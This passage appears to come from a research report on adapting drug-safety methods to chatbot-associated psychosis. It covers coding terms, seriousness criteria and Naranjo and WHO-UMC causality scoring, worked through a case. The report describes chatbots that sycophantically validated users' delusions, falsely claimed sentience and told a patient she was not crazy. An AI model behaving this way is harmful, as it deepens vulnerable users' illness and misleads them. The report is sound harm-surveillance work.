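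Even with these rules, coders often disagree about ambiguous reports. Garmann and colleagues gave 26 Norwegian drug safety officers 11 real descriptions and compared their choices with a standard the researchers had agreed with a MedDRA trainer. Only 36% of the answers matched exactly. One patient had complained of "feeling down and moody", unusual tiredness and low energy after starting a migraine medicine. The standard answer used five terms (depressed mood, mood swings, somnolence, fatigue and asthenia, meaning weakness). Only three of the 26 coders chose all five, although the coders had not found this task hard.

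The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous descriptions, so 36% is not a typical rate. They cite an FDA comparison of more than 3,000 codes in which patient groups and regulators disagreed less than 3% of the time. About two thirds of the wrong terms in the Norwegian test belonged to the same high level term as the right one, so an analyst counting at that level would still have found those reports. But relatives' descriptions of chatbot harm will often resemble the complaint about mood and tiredness, so the designers of a chatbot database should include such descriptions when they test whether coders agree.

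### Seriousness and severity

Severity is how intense an event is, while seriousness depends on what the event led to or put at risk. The EMA counts an event as serious if the patient dies, is in immediate danger of dying, needs to be admitted to hospital or stay there longer, suffers lasting disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other important medical events can count if they might endanger the patient or require treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. A severe migraine that passes in an evening is usually not serious, while a moderate allergic reaction that puts someone in hospital overnight is.

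Researchers sometimes confuse "serious" with "severe". *Post-marketing safety surveillance of dalfampridine for multiple sclerosis* describes the outcomes that make a report serious, such as death and hospitalisation, as "severe".

Regulators use seriousness to decide which reports to handle first. Death and hospital admission are among the outcomes they most want to prevent, and both can be checked against records, whereas a frightened parent and an experienced nurse may disagree about what counts as "severe". If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company normally has 15 calendar days to report it, and these cases get the highest priority for follow-up questions.

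A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's official labelling does not list it, or describes it as less severe or less specific than the reaction reported. Chatbots have no comparable list of known side effects. EMA tells companies to treat a reaction as unexpected when they are unsure, and a chatbot database could likewise treat every serious report as unexpected until someone compiles such a list.

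The seriousness criteria work well for suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions. They can also cover some cases of dependence, since EMA gives the development of dependency on a drug as an example of an important medical event. But they often miss gradual changes in belief. A man who quits his job and cuts off his family because of his new beliefs may never see a doctor, and his case may meet none of the criteria. The form needs a separate field for severity, because staff who read only serious reports promptly will leave cases like this until last.

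### Coding one report

Suppose someone in Britain writes to a database: "my brother stopped sleeping, said the chatbot had chosen him, and was sectioned". "Sectioned" means detained under mental health law, usually in a hospital. The EMA requires companies to keep the reporter's own words, so the coder saves the whole sentence before dividing it up.

| Reported words | Field | Entry | Question to ask the reporter |
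|---|---|---|---|
| "my brother" | Patient | Male, age unknown | How old is he, and did you see this yourself? |
| "the chatbot" | Suspect product | Not named | Which app did he use, and when? |
| "stopped sleeping" | Event | Insomnia | Was he unable to sleep, or did he stay up to chat? |
| "said the chatbot had chosen him" | Event | Delusion (provisional) | Did he believe it, and could anyone persuade him otherwise? |
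| "was sectioned" | Seriousness | Hospital admission | On what date, and what diagnosis did the doctors make? |

The word "brother" gives the patient's sex, which is enough to make him identifiable. The sibling can count as the reporter if the database staff know he or she is a real person. But "the chatbot" could be any of dozens of products. Until the sibling names one, the report has no usable suspect product and nobody can attribute it to a company.

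"Delusion" is the hardest entry to justify. Like "Insomnia", it is a preferred term in MedDRA, and a delusion is a symptom, so a coder who enters it has not made a diagnosis. However, the sibling reported only what the brother said, and the brother may have been joking or describing a game in which the chatbot played a character. The admission makes a delusion more likely but does not prove it. One coder might enter "Delusion" straight away, while another might wait for an answer to the follow-up question. TGA's coders can send a doubtful case for review with a note explaining the problem.

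When an illness or injury leads to a hospital admission or death, coders enter the illness or injury as the reaction. They record the admission under seriousness and the death under outcome. TGA tells them not to enter "hospitalisation" or "death" as a reaction. If the sibling had written only "my brother was sectioned because of the chatbot", the coder would have to enter an unspecified adverse event. By contrast, the OECD's label "Physical (death)" records the outcome without its cause, so analysts cannot tell a suicide from a death caused by bad medical advice.

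If the coder had written only "psychosis", the report would fall under the preferred term "Psychotic disorder", a diagnosis the sibling never reported. The record would omit the sleeplessness, which the sibling mentioned first. A psychiatrist would want to know about it, because people in a manic episode often sleep very little and have grand ideas about themselves, and because long periods without sleep can bring on psychotic symptoms. The record would also omit the chatbot's role in the man's belief, so an analyst couldn't distinguish him from a user who heard voices and never mentioned the chatbot. If the coder also left the seriousness field empty, the report would lose its priority.

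### When too many terms hide a harm

Coders can also make the opposite mistake and spread one harm over so many terms that nobody notices it. Suppose 30 relatives report much the same harm, and coders divide the reports equally among "Delusion", "Delusion of grandeur", "Paranoia", "Psychotic disorder" and "Abnormal behaviour". An analyst who scans the list sees five counts of six instead of one count of 30.

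Reports of a drug reaction give a weaker signal when coders enter each symptom separately instead of using the single term for the syndrome. A presentation to the International Society of Pharmacovigilance (ISoP, 2017) includes the example of DRESS, a dangerous reaction that combines symptoms such as rash and fever with damage to internal organs. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) explains that insomnia can be undercounted in clinical trials because one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", which have different preferred terms. Researchers also had to recode suicidal events in antidepressant trials because they had been poorly coded.

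Analysts find related reports using standardised queries, which are agreed lists of terms for one medical condition. These lists usually contain about 50 to 200 terms, according to *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*. Queries exist for psychosis and for suicide and self-harm, among others. A narrow search uses only terms that strongly indicate the condition, while a broad search adds terms that merely suggest it. The FDA's own grouping for depression, for example, has "Major depression" on the narrow list and "Crying", "Apathy" and "Suicide attempt" on the broad one. A broad search finds more real cases but also more false ones, so the FDA uses its broad lists mainly to decide where to look further.

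*Pharmacologic and genetic evidence converge on mechanisms of psychotic illness* shows how many drugs a search for a single term can miss. Fennessy, Cotter and colleagues (2025) used a hand-picked list of terms for psychotic symptoms to search more than 15 million reports in the World Health Organization's database, and found 276 drugs with a statistical link to those symptoms. Only 61 of them had a link to the term "Psychotic disorder", while 111 had a link to hallucinations.

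The choice of terms affects the count, as the choice of psychiatric definition does. In the FDA data, *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* counted 11,698 cases under "Mania" or "Hypomania", and 18,503 under a broader definition that included the bipolar spectrum. Anyone who publishes a count of chatbot harms should also publish the list of terms and the version of the MedDRA dictionary, which changes twice a year.

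Analysts can lose information at this stage even if the coders made no mistakes. *Characterization of Psychiatric Adverse Events Reported with Levetiracetam* kept only one of its chosen terms per report. Under that rule, the man in the example would count as a case of insomnia or delusion, but not both.

Proestel and colleagues recommend including an event in a search even if someone has already blamed it on another cause. If a heavy drinker in a drug trial develops pancreatitis, an investigator may attribute it to alcohol and overlook the drug. Similarly, a search for chatbot-associated psychosis should include people who already had bipolar disorder or used cannabis, since they may be most at risk. Those facts should be recorded in separate fields.

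### Product, batch and dose

Drug reports also describe the exposure. According to *Drug-induced movement disorder*, the FDA's public data come in seven linked files, which cover the patient, the drug, the reactions, the outcomes, the source of the report, the dates of treatment and the reason for it. The files on patients, reactions, outcomes and sources need little change for chatbots. The files on the drug, the dates and the reason for treatment need new content, because a chatbot can behave differently between users and from day to day, whereas a tablet has a known composition and a measurable dose.

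| Drug report | Possible chatbot equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Product | App, company and underlying model | One model can run in many apps, and one app can switch between models |
| Batch number | Model version and settings, or the date and time of use | Users often cannot see the version |
| Dose | Hours a day, number of messages, longest session | The content matters as well as the amount |
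| Dates of treatment | First use, last use and any breaks | The harmful conversations may start long after first use |
| Reason for treatment | Purpose, such as homework, company or health advice | The purpose can change during a conversation |
| No close equivalent | Memory state | It differs for every user |

A batch number lets investigators trace a faulty product to tablets that were made together. A chatbot's version number would serve part of the same purpose. The unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT from April 2025 was available for only days, so a report that lists only "ChatGPT, spring 2025" doesn't show whether the person used it. Most relatives will not know the version, but they may know the date, which should be enough for the company to work out the version.

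Two people who use the same model version on the same day can still have quite different exposures, because many chatbots have a memory feature. It stores details from earlier conversations and adds them to the text that the model receives in later ones. If a user has told the chatbot that he has a special mission, the chatbot may bring up the mission weeks later in a conversation about something else. The incident report should at least record whether memory was on and, if the user agrees, include a copy of the stored details.

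Dose is also hard to measure, because a message count treats two hundred messages about algebra the same as two hundred about having been chosen for a special purpose. Users also set their own dose, and illness can raise it, since someone who has stopped sleeping has more hours to chat. The form should therefore record how use changed over time and when the first symptoms appeared.

Drugs are less uniform than this comparison suggests. Patients skip doses, take several medicines at once or drink alcohol with them, and reporters often don't know the batch number. But investigators can usually find out what was in the tablet. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the tablet is the transcript, because replies are partly random and the company can't reliably recreate a conversation by running the same model again. A report with a transcript therefore deserves more weight as evidence of what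 the chatbot did, although the transcript can't show what the person did offline.

Designers may also want a standard code for exposure to a chatbot. Drug reports have a separate field for the product, which coders fill from a separate drug dictionary, so a chatbot database could also record the product without a new MedDRA term. A shared term would still help hospitals and drug regulators, who might otherwise mention the chatbot only in free text. MedDRA already has terms for some exposures. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) describes how MedDRA's maintainers added 68 terms for COVID-19 in April 2020, outside the normal schedule, including some for exposure to the virus. ICD-11 includes gaming disorder, which ties a diagnosis to one kind of digital product, but the diagnosis does not record which product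 a person used. Designers should search the current release of both classifications before inventing a code, and MedDRA's users can request a new term if none fits.

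## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a harm

A coded report can record that a man became deluded while he was using a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot contributed. Drug regulators assess this separately through causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product contributed to an adverse event in one person. Researchers have devised dozens of methods for this, and the two most widely used are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale. Both work less well for chatbots than for drugs, partly because they rely on what happens when a person stops using the product and starts again.

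### Two methods for single cases

The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories. The table condenses the criteria for each category from *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

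| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event, which is a specific, recognised reaction | Plausible response to stopping, and a satisfactory result on restarting if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response to stopping; no need to restart |
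| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | No criterion |
| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, that nobody can add to or verify | | |

Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, points out that a case should reasonably meet every criterion of its category. If the timing fits the drug perfectly but the patient's illness could also explain the event, the grade is "possible".

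In drug safety, dechallenge is what happens when a patient stops taking a product, and rechallenge is what happens when the patient restarts it. They are the closest a single case comes to an experiment because they compare the same person with and without the product. The antibiotic clarithromycin is an unusually clear example. According to *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of 34 patients who became manic on the drug found that symptoms began about four days after the first dose and that everyone recovered after stopping. All five patients who took it again relapsed.

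Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published their scale in 1981. It has ten questions, each with fixed points for "yes" and "no" and none for "do not know". LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs, gives the possible totals as −4 to 13. The drug is rated a "definite" cause if the total is 9 or more, "probable" if it is 5 to 8, "possible" if it is 1 to 4, and "doubtful" if it is 0 or less.

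The question about other possible causes can change the total by three points. It adds two points if the assessor has ruled out other causes and subtracts one if they exist. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a patient who became psychotic while taking the antibiotic cycloserine. The case scored 4, "possible", because other medicines that act on the nervous system might have caused the psychosis. If the doctors had ruled out those medicines, the score would have been 7, "probable".

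### How often assessors agree

Three of the scale's developers agreed fairly well when they applied it to 63 cases, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.71, according to LiverTox. When two reviewers in Spain applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries, they agreed on only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. The same reviewers reached a kappa of 0.71 with a method designed for liver injury, so questions written for chatbots might also work better than general ones.

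A new method needs testing by people other than its developers. The developers of the Liverpool tool, a revised version of the Naranjo scale, had reported high agreement between assessors. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced assessors in South Africa tried the tool on 48 hospital cases, with two assessors for each case. Kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system on the same cases. Whichever method they used, one assessor tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely".

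*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) found lower agreement in a Brazilian hospital, where a pharmacist and three pharmacy students applied ten methods to 44 cases. Kappa was 0.36 for the WHO-UMC system and 0.20 for the Naranjo scale. Differences in the raters' experience may explain part of the gap between the two hospitals. Both groups worked from clinical information that most reports of chatbot harm lack.

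### The case of Ms. A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional in California. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. She knew how language models worked but had never used a chatbot.

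After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Some of her requests were mundane, but in others she asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover, and over another sleepless night she became increasingly convinced that he had. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking rapidly, and certain that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

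Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine, tried three antipsychotics in turn and prescribed a sedative to take at night if needed. She went home after seven days, no longer delusional. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and had long conversations with it about whether a boy liked her. ChatGPT had meanwhile switched to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again had delusions about her brother and believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered in three days in hospital on the same antipsychotic as before.

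### Scoring the case

The table scores her first episode and counts the second as the result of restarting. The lenient column gives the chatbot link every point that LiverTox's instructions could arguably support, and the strict column gives only the points that are hard to dispute.

| Question | Yes / No | Lenient | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 | Detailed case reports now exist, but none settles the cause |
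| 2. Did the event appear after exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 | She may already have held the belief when she first asked about her brother |
| 3. Did it improve when exposure stopped? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 | She also received antipsychotics |
| 4. Did it return when exposure resumed? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 | Her medication and sleep had changed too |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | 0 | −1 | Sleep loss, a stimulant and possible bipolar disorder |
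| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 | There is no placebo chatbot |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | There is nothing to measure |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 | Her conviction grew during heavy use, but illness may have driven the use |
| 9. Had she reacted similarly before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | Hospital staff observed the psychosis |
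| **Total** | | **8** | **0** | "Probable" or "doubtful" |

Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same well-documented case differently, one choosing the lowest category and the other the category just below "definite". A careless assessor could reach "definite" by dismissing Ms. A's sleep loss and self-described tendency to magical thinking as mere risk factors, which LiverTox's instructions do not count as alternative causes. The assessor would then award two points on question 5, for a total of 10. But the instructions allow those points only after a systematic evaluation has excluded other causes, and her doctors had not yet excluded bipolar disorder.

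The strict total is also misleading because "doubtful" means that something other than the product probably caused the reaction, while most of the zeros in that column reflect missing or ambiguous evidence. On the Naranjo scale, an assessor who knows nothing about a case gives it the same total as one who has weighed good evidence on both sides.

Because of Question 1, the score depends on when the case is assessed. Pierre and colleagues knew of only one earlier case in the psychiatric literature, a psychosis in someone who had taken sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. A lenient assessor in 2025 would therefore have given no point for this question, for a total of 7. The point becomes available as other doctors publish similar cases, even though nothing about Ms. A has changed. But publication does not make those reports conclusive. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated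 psychosis" to avoid asserting a causal relationship, which nobody has yet established.

Questions 6 and 7 have no counterpart for chatbots. A neutral, unsycophantic chatbot would not work as a placebo, because it is still a chatbot and its user would probably notice the difference. No number of messages corresponds to a toxic concentration. Without these questions, the highest possible total is 11. If the person has died, questions 3 and 4 also drop out, and the maximum falls to 8, which is too low for any suicide to score as "definite", however strong the evidence from the conversations.

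The WHO-UMC system gives a steadier result. Ms. A became ill for the first time within hours of intensive chatbot use, which is reasonable timing for a link, but sleep loss, methylphenidate or an emerging mood disorder could also explain the episode, so the grade is "possible". To reach "probable", an assessor would have to argue that those other explanations are unlikely. The grade "unlikely" would require timing that made a link to the chatbot improbable. "Conditional" would have been a fair temporary grade while her doctors were still investigating bipolar disorder.

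Assessors usually apply the Naranjo scale to each suspected cause separately, so Ms. A's stimulant, methylphenidate, is scored as well. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* lists stimulants among the drugs that can bring on mania, which adds one point on question 1. Ms. A was taking methylphenidate before the psychosis began, which adds two points on question 2. When the scale is applied equally strictly to both, methylphenidate scores 3, "possible", and the chatbot scores 0.

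That result is a poor reason to blame the drug and rule out the chatbot. The evidence on methylphenidate comes mostly from people with bipolar disorder and is inconsistent. A Swedish study found 6.7 times the usual rate of mania in the first three months for patients without a mood stabiliser, but Danish and French studies did not confirm the increase. Manjhi and colleagues also note that the Naranjo scale assesses one drug at a time and does not account for interactions. A stimulant, a lack of sleep and an agreeable chatbot could together cause a harm that none of them would have caused alone.

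### Why stopping and restarting prove little here

Ms. A recovered away from ChatGPT and relapsed after going back to it, but other things in her life also changed, so her case cannot safely be compared to the clarithromycin cases.

| Factor | Before first admission | In hospital | Before relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Heavy use of GPT-4o | Apparently none | Extensive use, by then of GPT-5 |
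| Sleep | Very little | Sedative available | Little, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate | 40 mg a day | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three tried in turn | Stopped |

Every factor that could have made her worse was present before both episodes, and doctors or circumstances removed or countered it in between. Her recovery and relapse would look the same if the main cause had been sleep loss or the stimulant, or if the antipsychotic had been holding back an illness that was already under way. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* makes a similar point that improvement after stopping a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused the mania if the patient also received an antipsychotic or might have recovered anyway.

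Summaries easily lose details like these. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the case in a table of key literature as demonstrating relapse when the patient returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. That is accurate, but it omits the stimulants and the lost sleep. Pierre and colleagues themselves thought the second episode weakened the case against the chatbot, because the delusions "arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT".

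Rechallenge can mislead even when the same product is involved. In *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, doctors paused a diabetes drug for two weeks, and the patient's depression returned when they raised the dose again. About a quarter of the drug would still have been in the patient's body after the pause, so they called the result "supportive rather than confirmatory". Chatbots with a memory feature present the same difficulty. If details from earlier conversations are still stored, they can affect the chatbot's replies when a user returns after a month.

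Doctors cannot ethically test whether a chatbot contributed to a psychotic episode by asking the patient to resume the conversations that preceded it. They can instead look for people who changed one thing at a time, such as a man who stopped using his chatbot while his medication and sleep stayed the same. An assessor can recognise such a case only if the report gives a date for each change.

### What chat logs add

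Chat logs provide evidence that drug cases never have, because an investigator can see whether a belief came before or after the chatbot's support for it. Ms. A herself raised the idea of an AI version of her brother. ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible and that it could never replace him. After she supplied more details and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy", it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it assured her that she was not crazy.

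In this log, the belief came before the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages. That reading is reasonable, but it does not imply that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case in which the order seems to have been different. A 13-year-old girl in London asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot appears to have supplied an important idea, not just endorsed one. The girl also probably had a viral infection, drank highly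 caffeinated energy drinks, had relatives with mood disorders and was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder, so the WHO-UMC grade would again be "possible".

Researchers have begun to code chat logs systematically. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The model agreed moderately with the researchers on a sample of 560 messages (kappa = 0.57). The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

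Messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience, or in which either side expressed romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues recognise that such messages could prolong a conversation or result from its length. Their sample excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it cannot show how often the same replies leave other users unharmed.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) explains how to test time order statistically. A researcher first predicts how delusional a user's next message will be from the user's own earlier messages. If adding the chatbot's earlier messages improves the prediction, the chatbot's messages are said to "Granger-cause" the user's. This does not prove causation. A man who sleeps less each night may write stranger messages, which draw stranger replies, and then write stranger messages still. The replies would help to predict his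 decline even if sleep loss were driving all of it, and his sleep may not appear in the chat log.

To find out whether the chatbot made a difference, an investigator would have to know what would have happened to the same person without it. Ms. A might have recovered after a night's sleep, or she might have searched the web for traces of her brother and become just as ill. The chat log can't show which, because it records only what did happen. Courts face the same uncertainty when they apply their own tests of causation.

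A simulation can supply the missing comparison, but only for simulated people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes while talking to a chatbot that favours agreement. The researchers varied only the chatbot's sycophancy and found that it could make the user highly confident in a false belief, even if the chatbot stated only true facts but selected those that supported the user. The result makes the proposed mechanism more believable, but cannot show that it operated in Ms. A.

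### When the illness drives the use

Heavy chatbot use may be a result of illness, a possibility known as reverse causation. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training who co-wrote the report on Ms. A, compares it to a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than its cause. An article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes Sarma's two other possibilities. Chatbot use might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might make a susceptible person ill sooner or more severely.

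Survey evidence fits all three. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, which used a questionnaire to identify those with possible early signs of psychosis. Among people who had used AI chatbots, 22% of this higher-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The higher-risk group was no more likely to have tried a chatbot. Because the survey asked everyone only once, it cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

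In a single case, an assessor can look for signs of illness from before the person began using the chatbot heavily. Useful evidence includes missed work, a change in sleep, odd messages to friends, and a relative's recollection of when the person "stopped being himself". If the chat log begins with ordinary questions and the first signs appear weeks later, reverse causation is less likely but still possible, because the early phase of a psychotic illness can go unnoticed for months. In the London case, an assessor can use the three-month log to date the start of the conversations but not the start of the girl's illness.

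Cause and effect can run in both directions in the same person. A man who is becoming manic stays up to talk to a chatbot, the conversation keeps him awake, and the lack of sleep worsens the mania. Ms. A lost her first night's sleep to her job, so that sleep loss is a rival explanation for the harm. She spent the next sleepless night with ChatGPT, which may have harmed her partly by keeping her awake. The girl in London recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to her chatbot. An assessor who lists all sleep loss under "other causes" will underestimate the chatbot's contribution in cases like these.

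A chatbot contributed to a harm if, given everything else in the person's life, the harm would have been absent, later or milder without it. It need not be the only cause. Hospital records suggest that, in practice, the question is more often whether a chatbot contributed than whether it was the sole cause. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, identified 28 patients at a Tennessee medical centre whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. They relied on clinicians' notes and state that their design cannot establish causation.

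The Naranjo scale is poorly suited to harms with contributory causes, because question 5 deducts a point whenever something else could have caused the harm on its own. Assessors of chatbot cases should record other factors without treating each one as evidence that the chatbot did not contribute. For example, a chatbot can harm a person with bipolar disorder, and the disorder may make them easier to harm.

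### From one person to many

Knowing whether chatbots cause harm across a population may not settle whether one harmed a particular person, or vice versa. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people of a certain age would develop a first psychosis each year without chatbots, and that heavy chatbot use raises the figure to 15. A good study could detect the increase, but if the 15 patients looked alike, no doctor could tell which five would have stayed well without heavy chatbot use. Each case might deserve only a grade of "possible", even though heavy chatbot use caused five of them.

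A single thoroughly documented case can show that a chatbot probably contributed to one person's illness, but it does not establish how often this happens or whether chatbots help other people stay well.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page describes a similar division, in which staff use the WHO-UMC categories for single reports and the Bradford Hill considerations for a series of reports. The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out these nine considerations in 1965 for deciding whether an association is likely to be causal. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* notes that only temporality, meaning that the exposure comes before the outcome, is essential. Chat logs can help to establish this order, although the illness may have begun unnoticed before the chatbot use.

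Case reports do not contain the numbers needed to assess two considerations, strength and biological gradient. Strength is the size of the association, and measuring it requires rates of harm among users and comparable non-users. The 28 patients in Tennessee were 0.013% of those who received mental health care there, but that figure does not compare users with non-users. A biological gradient, or dose-response relationship, would mean that people who use chatbots more suffer more harm. Buck and Maheux found a pattern of this kind, but reverse causation could explain it.

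Consistency means that the association recurs in different places and circumstances, as *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* defines it. Doctors in California, Tennessee and London have described similar patients, which is some evidence of consistency. But press coverage may have led patients, relatives and clinicians to describe such cases in similar ways. Specificity, the expectation that a harm follows only one exposure, is of little use here because psychosis has many causes.

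The case for a causal link is stronger on plausibility, because sycophancy is a possible mechanism that researchers can model. Analogy adds a little support, since several researchers have compared chatbot cases to *folie à deux*, a long-recognized condition in which two people in close contact come to share a delusion.

Experiments would provide the most persuasive evidence, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* rules out deliberately varying a chatbot's behaviour to see who becomes deluded, because that would be unethical. However, companies change their models for other reasons, and researchers can compare harms before and after each change. In Tennessee, 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. This is consistent with the model causing harm, but the number of chatbot users was also growing, and clinicians may have become more likely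 to ask about chatbots and record the answer.

### Grading reports that leave out the evidence

Grading causation from news stories is questionable if even experienced assessors with hospital records disagree about it. A coder who marks a story "probable" may make a reporter's guess look like a medical judgement, and readers of the resulting statistics won't be able to tell. Pierre and colleagues warn that people the media describe as previously healthy may have had conditions that only a careful clinical history would reveal.

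Accounts from the people affected have gaps too. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* could establish how long the person had used a chatbot for only 64 of 185 accounts. Loss of sleep appeared in 15.7% of all 185 accounts, but other people may have lost sleep without mentioning it.

Missing information can raise a grade. A short news item about Ms. A might mention the chatbot's reassurances and her time in hospital but omit the lost sleep, the stimulant and the antipsychotics. A coder who relied on that item alone could award the points for recovery, relapse and the absence of other causes, and reach "definite". The full case report supports no more than "possible" on the WHO-UMC system.

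Grading causation with the WHO-UMC categories is better than leaving it ungraded, which would keep strong and weak cases mixed under the word "allegedly". If the sources do not establish the order of events, or contain no real information about other causes, the coder would have to grade the case "unassessable" when nobody can obtain more information, and "conditional" when a medical record or chat log might still arrive. An editor would return to conditional cases later.

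Assessors seem able to use the "unassessable" grade fairly consistently. In the South African test, the two assessors agreed that five of the 48 cases were unassessable and disagreed about three others. Coders of news stories would need the grade far more often, and might disagree more about whether a story contains enough information to judge. In a database that relies on the press, a high proportion of "unassessable" grades would accurately reflect how little press reports often reveal. Those reports would still count as adverse events, and a cluster of them could justify asking a company for its logs.

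Each grade also needs a record of the evidence behind it, such as a news story, a relative's account, a legal complaint, a complete or partial chat log, or a medical record. Legal complaints and company statements come from parties with a stake in the outcome, and excerpts from a chat log may leave out the chatbot's warnings or its most harmful replies. If the evidence is recorded, an analyst can check whether the "probable" cases are based on medical records or news stories, and a coder who later obtains the full log can change the grade.

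## Chatbot-associated psychosis

Coders can grade a chatbot's contribution to a psychosis only if the report describes one, but relatives and journalists use the word loosely. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thoughts, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, and a person can have one of them without the others.

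A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly regardless of the evidence against it (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Delusions in chatbot reports are often grandiose (the person claims a special power or mission) or persecutory (the person believes others intend harm). In a referential delusion, ordinary things such as song lyrics seem to carry a personal message.

Coders may find it hard to tell whether a belief about technology is false. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to focus more on how firmly the person holds the belief, how much of the day it occupies, and how it affects their life than on how plausible it sounds. For example, a man who says an app picks videos to suit his mood is probably right, but a clinician would suspect a delusion if he were certain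 the app reads his thoughts and had stopped going to work because of it.

A hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. Engineers use the same word for facts that a chatbot makes up, so searching an AI incident database for "hallucination" will return chatbot errors, such as invented court cases, as well as reports of people hearing voices. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* prefers "confabulation" for the chatbot errors, because a language model perceives nothing.

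Insight is a person's awareness that their psychotic experiences come from an illness. People often lose insight during psychosis and regain it as they recover, so they seldom report their own case while it is happening. Most reports will come from relatives at the time or from the person months later.

### A case definition

*The Parallel Consultation* uses "AI-associated psychosis" for the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms, particularly delusions, in temporal association with chatbot use, and notes that it is not an established diagnosis. The same wording can define chatbot-associated psychosis if coders can check each part of it. A report counts as a case when it meets all of these criteria:

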